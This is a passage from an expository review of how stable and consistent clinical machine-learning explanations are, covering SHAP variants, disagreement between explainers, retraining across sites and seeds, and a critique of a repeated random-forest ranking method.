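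An ensemble gives each patient one explanation, just as a single network does, which weakens the case against ensembles. Shapley values add up across models, so with a fixed reference population, the SHAP values of an averaged prediction are the averages of the members' SHAP values. Disagreement among the members helps show how far to trust that explanation, and training only one network hides it.

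### Why published rank correlations can be high

Some recent clinical papers report that different models agree closely about which features matter. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) trained ten kinds of model on 197 patients to predict poor pain control after abdominal surgery. Rank correlations between the models' feature importances were 0.75 to 0.98. In *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani (2026) compared three boosted-tree models of mental health among 1,600 adults in Pune, India, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.95.

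Both papers compared group-level feature rankings, which can agree perfectly even when the feature rankings for individual patients differ. In the invented example below, two refits of a model predict the same risk for every patient, 5 percentage points above the base value.

| Patients | Refit 1: breathing rate | Refit 1: blood pressure | Refit 2: breathing rate | Refit 2: blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
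| First half | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Second half | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Breathing rate leads the group ranking in both refits, with identical averages, yet the leading feature has changed for every single patient.

A high rank correlation can also hide changes at the top of the list, because it counts all features equally. Deshmukh and colleagues used 18 features. If retraining swapped the top three with the fourth, fifth and sixth and left the other 12 in place, the correlation between the old and new rankings would be 0.94, even though the two top-three sets would share no features.

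The choice of models and features raises the figures further. Deshmukh and colleagues compared three versions of the same basic method, trained on the same people. Several of Wang and colleagues' features came from two pain scores recorded four and eight hours after surgery: the scores themselves, their average, the change between them, and the square of the first. Depending on the model, pain features accounted for about 70–95% of total importance. Models that rank pain above age and other illnesses will have similar rankings even if they put different pain features first.

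Wang and colleagues' rankings depended heavily on how they defined the outcome. Their main definition counted patients who had severe pain at 24 hours or needed extra pain relief. When they counted only severe pain, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.086. The AUROC of one of their leading models also fell from 0.799 to 0.566, so the new ranking may be largely noise.

### The number of patients

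Low accuracy can come from having too few patients or from lacking the right features. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) tested which of these distorts a feature ranking more. They started with artificial datasets of 10,000 cases and 20 independent features of steadily increasing importance, and trained random forests on 100 bootstrap samples. They then either repeatedly halved the number of cases or removed features, starting with the most important, and compared each new ranking with the original.

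Removing features barely changed the importance ranking of those that remained, even when the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Removing cases changed the ranking more, and it deteriorated quickly once the AUROC dropped below about 0.8.

Lee and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which every feature is yes or no, and the outcome occurs when a weighted sum passes a threshold. To learn that one feature outweighs another, the model needs patients close enough to the threshold that the difference between the two weights decides the outcome. Among those patients, at least one must have only the first feature and at least one only the second. If there are *d* decisive patients, and each feature is present half the time, the probability of having both kinds is

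$$1-2\left(\tfrac34\right)^d+\left(\tfrac12\right)^d$$

By their rough approximation, with 20 features of steadily increasing weight, about one patient in 210 is decisive for two neighbouring features. With a sample of 500, which contains about two such patients, the probability is 12.5%. With a sample of 5,000, which contains about 24, the probability is over 99%.

Across six real medical datasets with 198 to 1,569 patients, removing features disturbed the ranking less than removing patients in three datasets and more in the other three. The difference was statistically significant in one dataset in each group. Features in real data overlap, so when one is removed, the model may rely more on others, which then rise in the ranking. In most comparisons, discarding correlated features beforehand shifted the results towards those from artificial data.

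In the published version, which uses four real datasets, Baruzzo and Di Camillo (2025) report that rankings also stayed stable when features were removed from real data. They conclude that a ranking from an inaccurate model can still be valid if the model is inaccurate because it lacks features, rather than because it was trained on too few patients. The earlier results make this less certain for correlated clinical features. Both versions also study group rankings, and a sample large enough to stabilize a group ranking may be too small to stabilize an individual patient's.

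### Another hospital

When a model is refitted at another hospital, the patients, treatments and record-keeping all change at once. Song, Yu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 153,821 admissions to one US health system to predict kidney injury within 48 hours (*Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, 2020). They then tested the model at five other health systems and refitted it at each.

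The original model's AUROC for moderate-to-severe injury was 0.81 on later patients from its own system and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. Refitting usually helped. At one site, the AUROC for any kidney injury rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

Creatinine (the standard blood test of kidney function), age, height, body mass index, haemoglobin and a clotting test were among the 100 most important features at all six sites. Many other features were important at only one or two sites. Vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys, ranked second in the original model, but the other five sites recorded it under different codes, so its absence from their rankings is not evidence that it was safer there. Similarly, different sites relied on different types of glucose test.

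The direction of an effect could also change. In models without creatinine and a related kidney test, higher haemoglobin was associated with higher risk at one site and lower risk at another, and had no significant effect at the other four. The paper's results and discussion are inconsistent about which site was which. Song and colleagues suggest that one site's haemoglobin readings were systematically higher among patients with moderate-to-severe injury.

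A difference between two hospitals' feature rankings may reflect differences in their patients, treatment habits or databases. A hospital that uses another hospital's model without retraining it avoids the change in rankings, but its patients' explanations are then based on what the model learned from the other hospital's patients and records.

### Several records from one person

Researchers can only call two models equally accurate if they test them properly. A common mistake is to split the data by record when each person contributes several records. The same person can then appear in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by recognising people instead of disease.

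Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured this effect in 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They changed only how they split the data, keeping the same kind of model and number of folds. The AUROC for detecting the disease was 0.892 when they split by recording and 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings in the same fold.

They found a similar problem in a dataset used to predict symptom severity in 42 people with Parkinson's disease, each recorded about 140 times. The model appeared to explain about 10% of the variation in severity when they split the data by recording. When they split it by person, the model did slightly worse than predicting the same average severity for everyone.

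Age had the largest SHAP values in that dataset, nearly twice those of the leading voice measurement. With only 42 people, age nearly identifies a person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the model tested with data split by recording had mostly learned to identify patients. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the SHAP values came from the analysis that split the data by person.

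Splitting by person, as leave-one-subject-out validation does, prevents the leak. Many researchers check stability by shuffling the rows of the dataset and running the splitting software again, but this may not change the split. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that GroupKFold, a widely used tool, put the same people in the same folds after each of ten shuffles, so all ten repeats were the same test.

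## Do different explanation methods agree about the same patient, and are they right?

Two explanation methods can rank the features behind a single prediction differently even when neither makes a calculation error, usually because they define importance differently. These definitions differ most when features are correlated, as many clinical measurements are.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

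Suppose each patient's record contains the same blood test twice, in different units. After rescaling, the two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal and average 0 across patients. The model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. For a patient who is 2 units above average, the output is 2, which an explanation method has to divide between the two features.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ in how they fill in unknown features, as described earlier. Marginal values fill in *x*₁ from the whole reference population even when *x*₂ is known, so revealing *x*₂ alone doesn't change the expected output. Conditional values draw only on patients who match on the known features. Everyone who matches this patient on *x*₂ also has an *x*₁ of 2, so revealing *x*₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 2.

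| Feature revealed first | Marginal: *x*₁ | Marginal: *x*₂ | Conditional: *x*₁ | Conditional: *x*₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation does not need to be perfect. If the features have the same spread and a correlation of *ρ*, and the expected value of one rises in a straight line with the other, the conditional values are

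$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$$

If *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.9, a patient with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1.5 gets attributions of 0.325 for *x*₁ and 0.675 for *x*₂, so *x*₂ ranks first even though the model ignores it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed the same effect with data from a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional values gave it some, and gave the other features less, because it is correlated with features the model used.

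The argument for marginal values is that they are faithful to the model. Mistyping *x*₂ would not change the prediction, so zero is the right attribution for anyone checking what the software did. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of loan defaults by replacing each applicant's highest-ranked features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. For a linear model this result is almost guaranteed, since replacing a feature with its average removes exactly its marginal attribution.

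Supporters of conditional values argue that they are faithful to the data. In another test, Chen and colleagues took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values gave some credit back to the dropped genes, and ranking by them found more of the 40. But marginal values also spread credit more widely when the model was an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, so choosing a different model can partly achieve the same effect.

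Another advantage of conditional values is that they can stay the same when a model is retrained. A refit that used *x*₂ instead of *x*₁ would predict the same output for every patient, but the marginal attributions would switch from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2. The conditional ones would stay at 1 and 1, because they depend only on predictions for combinations of values that real patients have. However, a clinician cannot tell from the conditional values which of the two tests the model uses.

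Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent, partly because they require running the model on implausible combinations of feature values absent from its training data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional approach is unsound from a causal perspective and recommends marginal values. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, warn of misconceptions about the supposed trade-off between model and data.

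Marginal values seem the better default for a clinician who wants to know why an alarm went off, because the alarm came from the model. But a measurement with a low marginal attribution can still be informative about the patient.

Papers also use the label "Shapley" for different calculations. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, which describes a model for diagnosing kidney stones, chose the marginal approach because the model's features are correlated. It replaced one feature at a time with values from 100 reference patients, kept the others at the patient's own values, and recorded the average change in the prediction. This is only the last step of the Shapley calculation, in which all the other features are already known. The paper states that the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, but this is generally true only for models without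 interactions. In the earlier example with fast breathing and low blood pressure, this method would give 14.4 and 13.5 percentage points, which sum to 27.9 instead of 19.9.

### The disagreement problem

Explainers outside the Shapley family can differ even more. A gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of a feature. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 0.1 per breath per minute and 0.5 per degree of temperature, and a patient is 10 breaths per minute and 0.4 degrees above average. The gradient ranks temperature first, by 0.5 to 0.1, while SHAP ranks respiratory rate first, by 1.0 to 0.2. Both are correct, but only the SHAP values depend on how far the patient is from average.

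Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought that attribution values were not comparable between methods.

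Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both explanations, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match in both position and sign. The remaining measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

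They then compared six explainers on non-clinical data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On the defendants, the plain gradient agreed closely with a version averaged over noisy copies of the case, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. The two groups agreed poorly with each other, as the temperature example would suggest. When the model was a neural network, the feature rankings from 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers were negatively correlated for several defendants.

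Feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures, but much of it would be expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features in the defendants' data, and two random lists of five from those seven would share 71% of their features on average.

Data scientists had no reliable way to settle such conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

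### Group rankings from health records

*Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) found similar disagreement between group-level feature rankings based on coefficients, permutation importance and SHAP. The model, a logistic regression with 50 features and an AUROC of 0.78, used the records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over to predict death within 90 days of a visit to a general practitioner.

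The three top-five lists contained nine different features, and only two appeared in all three. Recent use of goserelin, a hormone treatment mainly for prostate cancer, ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of settings. Markus and colleagues defined permutation importance as the loss of accuracy, but only 1.9% of the patients died. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be 98.1% accurate, so shuffling a feature can lower accuracy only slightly. The SHAP ranking is also puzzling, because high blood pressure did not reach the top five. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature's mean absolute SHAP value depends on both its coefficient and its frequency. High blood pressure ranked fourth by coefficient and is surely more common than goserelin use, so it should outrank goserelin by SHAP as well.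 Sampling error may explain this, since the ranking came from approximate SHAP values for 1,000 patients.

Other group-level comparisons range from almost no agreement to complete agreement. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME ranked the same three features highest: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. The paper concludes that these are indisputably the core predictors, whatever the explanation method. That conclusion is too strong, because both methods explained the same model, and another equally accurate model might rely on other features.

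### Rankings for the same patient

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) was an early study to compare explanation methods directly for individual patients. It used two datasets. One came from adult wards at a Brisbane hospital, where the models predicted whether a vital sign would trigger a "red flag" alert within eight hours. The other came from a children's hospital, where they predicted readmission within 30 days.

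Brankovic and colleagues trained a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset, running each algorithm five times. They applied SHAP to the trees and the network. They also explained the network with deep Taylor decomposition, which works backwards through the layers and divides each unit's output among its inputs. The resulting attributions are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature lowered the risk.

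The group-level lists for deterioration, from the first run, look much alike.

| Rank | Logistic regression, coefficients | Boosted trees, SHAP | Neural network, SHAP | Neural network, deep Taylor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Oxygen saturation | Number of vital signs recorded |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Length of stay | Length of stay |
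| 3 | Respiratory rate | Systolic pressure | Systolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |
| 4 | Lowest systolic pressure | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of vital signs recorded | Systolic pressure |
| 5 | Diastolic pressure | Lowest oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate | Oxygen flow rate |

The two explanations of the neural network contain the same five features, and four of these also appear for the boosted trees. For individual patients, the methods agree far less on features after the top one.

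| Features compared | Deterioration | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading feature | 84% | 55% |
| Top two, in any order | 20% | Under 1% |
| Top three | Under 3% | – |

In at least 64% of the deterioration cases, the methods agreed on the leading feature but not on the top two. Group-level agreement was a poor guide to agreement for individual patients. For readmission, the number of previous inpatient stays ranked first in all four group lists, yet the methods agreed on the leading feature for only 55% of patients. For deterioration, three different features ranked first in the group lists, but the methods agreed on the leading feature for a higher share of patients.

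Some of the disagreement in these percentages comes from the models rather than the explainers, because the comparison combines two explainers with two kinds of model. The comparison also includes only correctly predicted events, and explanations of false alarms might agree less. Counting only complete matches is strict too, since two explanations that share two of their top three features count as disagreeing.

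The 84% is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. An administrative feature such as length of stay ranked first in 37% of the SHAP explanations for boosted trees but only 2.7% of the deep Taylor explanations. If both sets of explanations covered the same patients, the two methods disagreed on the top feature for at least 34% of them, so all the methods could have agreed for at most about 66%. The two models may have made correct predictions for different patients, or the 84% may partly reflect agreement between runs of a single method. Agreement should also have been higher when different summaries of one vital sign, such as the lowest and the average oxygen saturation, were counted as matches, but the reported figure is slightly lower, at 82%.

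Agreement on direction followed a similar pattern. For deterioration, SHAP gave the leading feature the same sign in the trees and the network 99% of the time. Agreement fell to 86% for the top five features and 58% for all features. For readmission, the figures were 97%, 75% and 41%.

A companion paper, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), suggests how much the model matters. It used a different type of neural network for deep Taylor decomposition, and the patient's level of consciousness, previously outside the top five, now led the group-level list for deterioration. Only two of the five features matched the SHAP list, which was identical to the boosted-tree list above. When both explainers were applied to the same network, all five had matched. If a comparison changes both the model and the explainer,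 it is easy to blame the explainer for disagreement that comes partly from the model.

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by applying SHAP and LIME to one fixed random forest on each of four public health datasets. The study used rank correlation to compare the top five features for each patient. SHAP and LIME agreed more closely than the other pairs of methods tested, though the level of agreement varied by dataset. LIME's explanations were simpler but reproduced the model's output less accurately and varied more between patients.

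*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. They shared an average of 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression, so the simpler model did not produce closer agreement. However, the study appears to compare SHAP rankings for a whole disease stage with LIME rankings for one representative patient. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing a group with an individual, not from the methods themselves.

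### Did the explanation name the right vital sign?

Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, so Brankovic and colleagues checked the explanation for each correct deterioration prediction against the measurement that later set off the red flag, as recorded by the hospital's system. This could be blood pressure, pulse or oxygen saturation, for example. An explanation counted as a match if its leading feature was that measurement or a summary of it, such as its minimum or average.

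The last column below is calculated from the other two and excludes explanations that rank length of stay first, because these can never match a vital sign. The results agree with the paper's figure of 75–80%, which also excludes these cases.

| Explanation | Matches, all cases | Cases led by an administrative feature | Matches after excluding them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
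| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The exclusion is fair if the test is meant to measure how well an explanation describes the model, because an explanation that ranks length of stay first may do that perfectly. But a clinician who wants to know what is about to go wrong learns little from such an explanation, and for boosted trees length of stay came first in more than a third of cases. The 48% is the better estimate of how often that clinician would see the right vital sign ranked first. Ranking only the vital signs, and scoring every patient, would have avoided the choice between the two figures.

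Neither set of figures comes with a baseline, so we can't tell how much the explanations added. For example, if 60% of red flags came from low oxygen saturation, a note that always named oxygen saturation would match 60% of the time without any explainer. Naming whichever vital sign was already closest to its alert threshold might do even better.

The trigger is also an imperfect standard for judging an attribution, because an attribution describes the model, not the patient's future. A model might predict an alert because a patient is breathing fast, but low oxygen saturation might then trigger the first alert. An attribution that identified breathing rate would describe the model correctly but would not match the trigger. An inaccurate attribution could also match by chance. Brankovic and colleagues considered only the first red flag, so a vital sign that crossed its threshold soon afterwards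 did not count.

The trigger also differs from the underlying cause of the deterioration. Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe the alert system in *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*. A red flag in this system means that a vital sign has crossed a set threshold. In one of their examples, a low respiratory rate ranked first in the explanation, and they interpreted it as a sign of the kind of respiratory failure caused by too much opiate medication. A later alert for slow breathing would confirm the low rate but not that opiates caused it. This is also a favourable setting for explanations, because vital signs are both inputs to the model and the basis for defining the outcome. A model that predicts death or readmission has no such direct match between its inputs and its outcome.

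The team later judged the explanations more harshly. The 2023 paper calls them potentially reliable and actionable when a vital sign is the top-ranked feature, though it advises against using them to guide treatment until they meet further conditions. The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), reports nearly the same range of matches, 47% to 80%, but concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide clinical interventions, though still useful for finding faults in models.

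Explanations can also be checked against medical knowledge, but this standard has a similar weakness. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a study by Stenwig and colleagues in which SHAP rankings for several intensive-care models often conflicted with one another and with medical theory. An implausible ranking may accurately describe a model that has learned something implausible, in which case rejecting the explanation would hide the model's fault.

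### Tests with a known answer

Qureshi and colleagues report that SHAP values reconstruct the random forest's output exactly. This rules out some calculation errors, but it doesn't show that SHAP divided the output correctly among the features. In the example of the duplicated blood test, giving the two copies values of 2 and 0 reconstructs the output just as exactly as giving them 1 and 1.

Researchers have tried to build stricter tests by defining a correct attribution in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's true importance by how the prediction changes when that feature is altered or removed. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) opens with four different explanations of one diabetes prediction. It instead favours explanations that identify the features most predictive of the model's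 output, and it requires tests to use only realistic combinations of values.

These standards conflict for the duplicated blood test. Altering *x*₂ never changes the prediction, so its true importance is zero by the 2026 definition. But *x*₂ predicts the model's output perfectly, so by the 2025 criterion it is as good a choice as *x*₁. A benchmark's definition of a correct answer can therefore favour marginal or conditional values.

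The details of scoring also matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on non-clinical tables, drops the signs of all attributions and rescales them to add up to 1 before comparing methods, so an explainer that reported every harmful feature as protective would not be penalized. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the model.

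## Can repeated training give each patient a stable ranking?

The usual remedy for a noisy measurement is to repeat it and average the results. The same can work for feature importance that changes with the random seed. Suppose that respiratory rate has a mean importance of 0.30 over many refits and blood pressure has 0.28. Each score also varies independently from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04. If *B* runs go into the average, the probability of getting the two features in the wrong order is

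$$P=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.30-0.28}{0.04\sqrt{2/B}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The table also shows a gap one tenth the size.

| Runs averaged | Wrong order, gap of 0.02 | Wrong order, gap of 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 49% |
| 25 | 4% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 36% |
| 400 | Practically never | 24% |

Averaging scores over repeated training runs can quickly rank features whose importance clearly differs, but near-ties take many more runs, since a gap one tenth the size needs 100 times as many. Averaging also doesn't change what the score measures, so if every run measures importance for a cohort, the average is just a more stable measure of importance for that cohort.

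### Four hundred forests per subject

Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*, built a method on repeated training. They wanted rankings for individual patients without the cost of training a separate model on each person's data. Their method uses random forests:

1. Leave one subject out of the data.
2. Set the random seed to the subject's index plus the trial number, and train a forest on everyone else.
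3. Predict the left-out subject's outcome. If the prediction is right, record the forest's most important features. If it is wrong, record nothing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 400 times.
5. Rank the recorded sets of features by how often they occur. The top set gives the subject's ranking.
6. After doing this for every subject, pool the sets and rank them again to get the group's ranking.

Counting whole sets can give a different result from averaging. If the top two features in ten runs are A and B four times, C and D three times, and C and E three times, the most common pair is A and B, even though C reached the top two more often than either.

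For step 3, Vos and colleagues used the forest's built-in importance score after finding SHAP and LIME slower and sensitive to the random seed. The built-in score is also sensitive to the seed, which is why they needed the method.

### Rerunning a schizophrenia study

Vos and colleagues started by rerunning published work. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) had used data from trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond. The models were accurate in the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in other trials.

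Vos and colleagues took the original code and the data on 1,513 patients from five trials, kept only the random forests and one definition of remission, and set every seed to 42. They compared their results with the original ones using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the patients who reached remission and those who did not. Within a trial, with no separate test patients, it was 0.735, compared with 0.737 originally. In trials left out of the training, it was 0.539, compared with 0.537. Scores for some individual trials changed much more, especially the trial in older adults.

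They conclude that the rerun fell short of three standards of reproducibility: the same code gives the same results, a new implementation gives similar results, and a different experiment supports the same conclusion. That seems too harsh, because the overall scores barely changed and the original finding reappeared. Running the code with different seeds also doesn't test whether the unaltered code gives the same results.

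Vos and colleagues saw the poor transfer between trials as a reason to look for a method that copes better with differences between patients. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that the original models had too many uninformative features. They pooled 18 trials, so that training and test patients came from the same mixture. Random forests with 33 features had an average balanced accuracy of 0.61, which fell to 0.53 when they added 104 features of pure noise. If this is the cause, the remedy is to use fewer features or more patients, not to repeat the training with new seeds.

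### Results on the other datasets

Of the nine datasets, Vos and colleagues label five as medical. The other four describe colleges, cars, glass and diamonds. They compared two seeds, 42 and 43, under several validation methods, including an 80/20 split (training on 80% of the cases and testing on the rest), and then applied the repeated trials. The main text gives these results for three datasets:

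| Dataset | Ordinary training | Repeated trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, 683 cases | Cell size ranked first with an 80/20 split and bare nuclei with other methods; the next four features changed with the seed | Group ranking stable within 256 trials |
| Diabetes, 351 cases | The two seeds agreed with an 80/20 split but not with ten-fold cross-validation | Group ranking stable within 400 trials; subject 1's ranking differed from it |
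| Alzheimer's disease, 48 people | The top fives from an 80/20 split and ten-fold cross-validation shared only one feature | Every subject's ranking matched the group's |

These comparisons show that rankings can change, but two seeds are too few to measure how much. The accuracy figures can also shift by several percentage points because of a few cases. On the diabetes data with an 80/20 split, changing the seed raised accuracy from 91.4% to 97.1%, a difference of only four of the 70 held-out cases.

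Random forests can also give much more stable rankings than this. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.990 between SHAP rankings of random forests trained with different seeds on elite football data, compared with 0.909 for neural networks. Repeated training could have made the overall rankings from those forests only slightly more stable.

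The dataset that Vos and colleagues call diabetes may be ionosphere, a dataset of radar measurements. They list 351 cases and 35 features. According to *Diversity Forests* (Hornung, 2020), the standard diabetes dataset has 768 cases and 8 predictors, while ionosphere has 351 cases and 34 predictors, or 35 columns with the outcome. If Vos and colleagues mixed up the files, then subject 1, the only example they show of a subject who differs from the group, is a radar signal.

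### Whose ranking is it?

For each patient, the forest's built-in score is calculated from a forest trained on all the other patients. Vos and colleagues call this score out-of-bag importance. It is permutation importance calculated for each tree on the roughly one third of training patients missing from that tree's random sample, so it never uses the left-out patient's own blood pressure or creatinine.

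The patient's record can therefore affect the ranking only by being absent from the training data and by determining which runs count as correct. If we replaced it with any other record that the same forests classified correctly, the ranking would not change.

In the breast cancer data, the forests for any two patients share 681 of their 682 training patients, so the 683 subject-level rankings are really group-level rankings for 683 almost identical groups.

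The method's ranking is far from what a clinician needs, as the earlier ten-patient example shows. One of the ten carries a rare blood marker that greatly raises the risk of death. To rank the carrier's features, the method trains forests on the other nine people, none of whom has the marker. A tree cannot split on a value that never varies, so the marker gets zero importance for the carrier, although SHAP ranked it as the carrier's top feature. Only the forests for the other nine people could use the marker, because their training data include the carrier.

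Vos and colleagues suggested in their 2024 preprint that subject-level importance could help decide which biomarkers to collect for each individual. They left this suggestion out of the published version. In the ten-patient example, following it would mean skipping the marker test for the only patient who would test positive.

In the Alzheimer's result, any two subjects' forests shared 46 of their 47 training subjects, so the rankings should match whether or not the 48 people are alike. The match does show that no single person was responsible for the group ranking, which matters in such a small dataset.

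A ranking is repeatable if running the procedure again gives the same ranking, and patient-specific if it depends on the patient's own measurements. A list that put age first for everyone would be repeatable but useless for telling patients apart.

### Keeping only the correct predictions

The filter in step 3 does add some information about the patient to the ranking. Suppose half of the forests rely mostly on lactate and half on blood pressure, and a patient who later deteriorates has high lactate but normal blood pressure. If the lactate forests are right about this patient 90% of the time and the blood pressure forests 30%, three quarters of the recorded runs will come from lactate forests. Lactate then correctly rises in this patient's ranking.

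The filter works only when the forests disagree about the patient. Ordinary leave-one-out accuracy was 97% on the breast cancer data and 100% on the Alzheimer's data, so the filter probably removed few runs. A patient whom every forest misclassifies gets no ranking, and one whom only eight of 400 forests classify correctly gets a ranking based on those eight. Greene and colleagues found that models tend to misclassify the same people repeatedly, often those with unusual backgrounds, so the method may fail most often for patients who differ from the group.

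The filter also requires the true outcome, which a doctor does not yet know when deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care. The published method can therefore rank features only for past cases.

The filter may have affected the reported accuracy too. Vos and colleagues report 99.5% for repeated trials on the breast cancer data, compared with 97% for ordinary leave-one-out validation. But each trial is a leave-one-out test with a new seed, so the average over all trials should stay near 97%. They don't explain how they combined as many as 400 predictions per patient into one score. Counting a patient as correct if any trial was right, for example, would raise the reported accuracy. An 80/20 split scored 100% on the same data, so the paper's claim of higher predictive accuracy has little support.

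### What the refits have in common

Setting the seed to the subject's index plus the trial number means neighbouring subjects share 399 of their 400 seeds. Across the 48 people in the Alzheimer's data, 19,200 trials would use only 447 different seeds. Vos and colleagues respond that no forest is trained on the subject it is tested on. That rules out leakage, but two subjects' rankings can still agree partly because they share random seeds. The effect is probably small after 400 trials. Hashing the index and trial number together, an option they mention, would remove most of it.

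A more serious limit is that all the refits for a subject use the same training patients. In Miller and Blume's simulations, new training patients changed a neural network's predictions more than a new seed did, especially with small samples. In the opening example, suppose that the choice of training patients also moves each importance score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging over 400 seeds removes almost all of the variation due to the seed but none of the variation due to the choice of patients. A second batch of 400 seeds would then give the same order almost every time, but a ranking from a new sample of patients would still put the two features in the wrong order about 32% of the time.

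Feature rankings differ between validation methods partly because an 80/20 split and ten-fold cross-validation train on different patients. The repeated trials avoid this difference by always using the same validation scheme, but that doesn't show that another sample of patients would give the same ranking. Vos and colleagues also write that repeated trials capture how a feature's importance changes over time, but every trial reuses the same records.

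A simpler way to remove the effect of the seed is to grow one larger forest. A forest's importance score is an average over its trees, so averaging the scores of 400 forests is equivalent to growing one forest with 400 times as many trees. *Optimising random forest for prediction based decision-making processes* notes that common R packages grow 500 trees by default, and that this was too few for stable importance scores in its genetic example. The University of Göttingen's *optRF* software estimates how stability improves with the number of trees and recommends a number for a given dataset.

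Vos and colleagues chose 400 trials because the importance scores no longer varied at that point. But a running average always settles, even when two features are nearly tied. With the 0.002 gap from the opening table, one more run after the first 256 would typically change the difference between the two averages by only about 0.0002, so the order would look settled. Yet two separate batches of 256 runs would give different orders 41% of the time. Comparing separate batches would be a better test, but Vos and colleagues report no figures from such a comparison. In their summary of methods, they rate leave-one-out validation as moderately stable and leave-one-subject-out as unstable, although the two are the same procedure when each person has one record.

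### Agreement with known biomarkers

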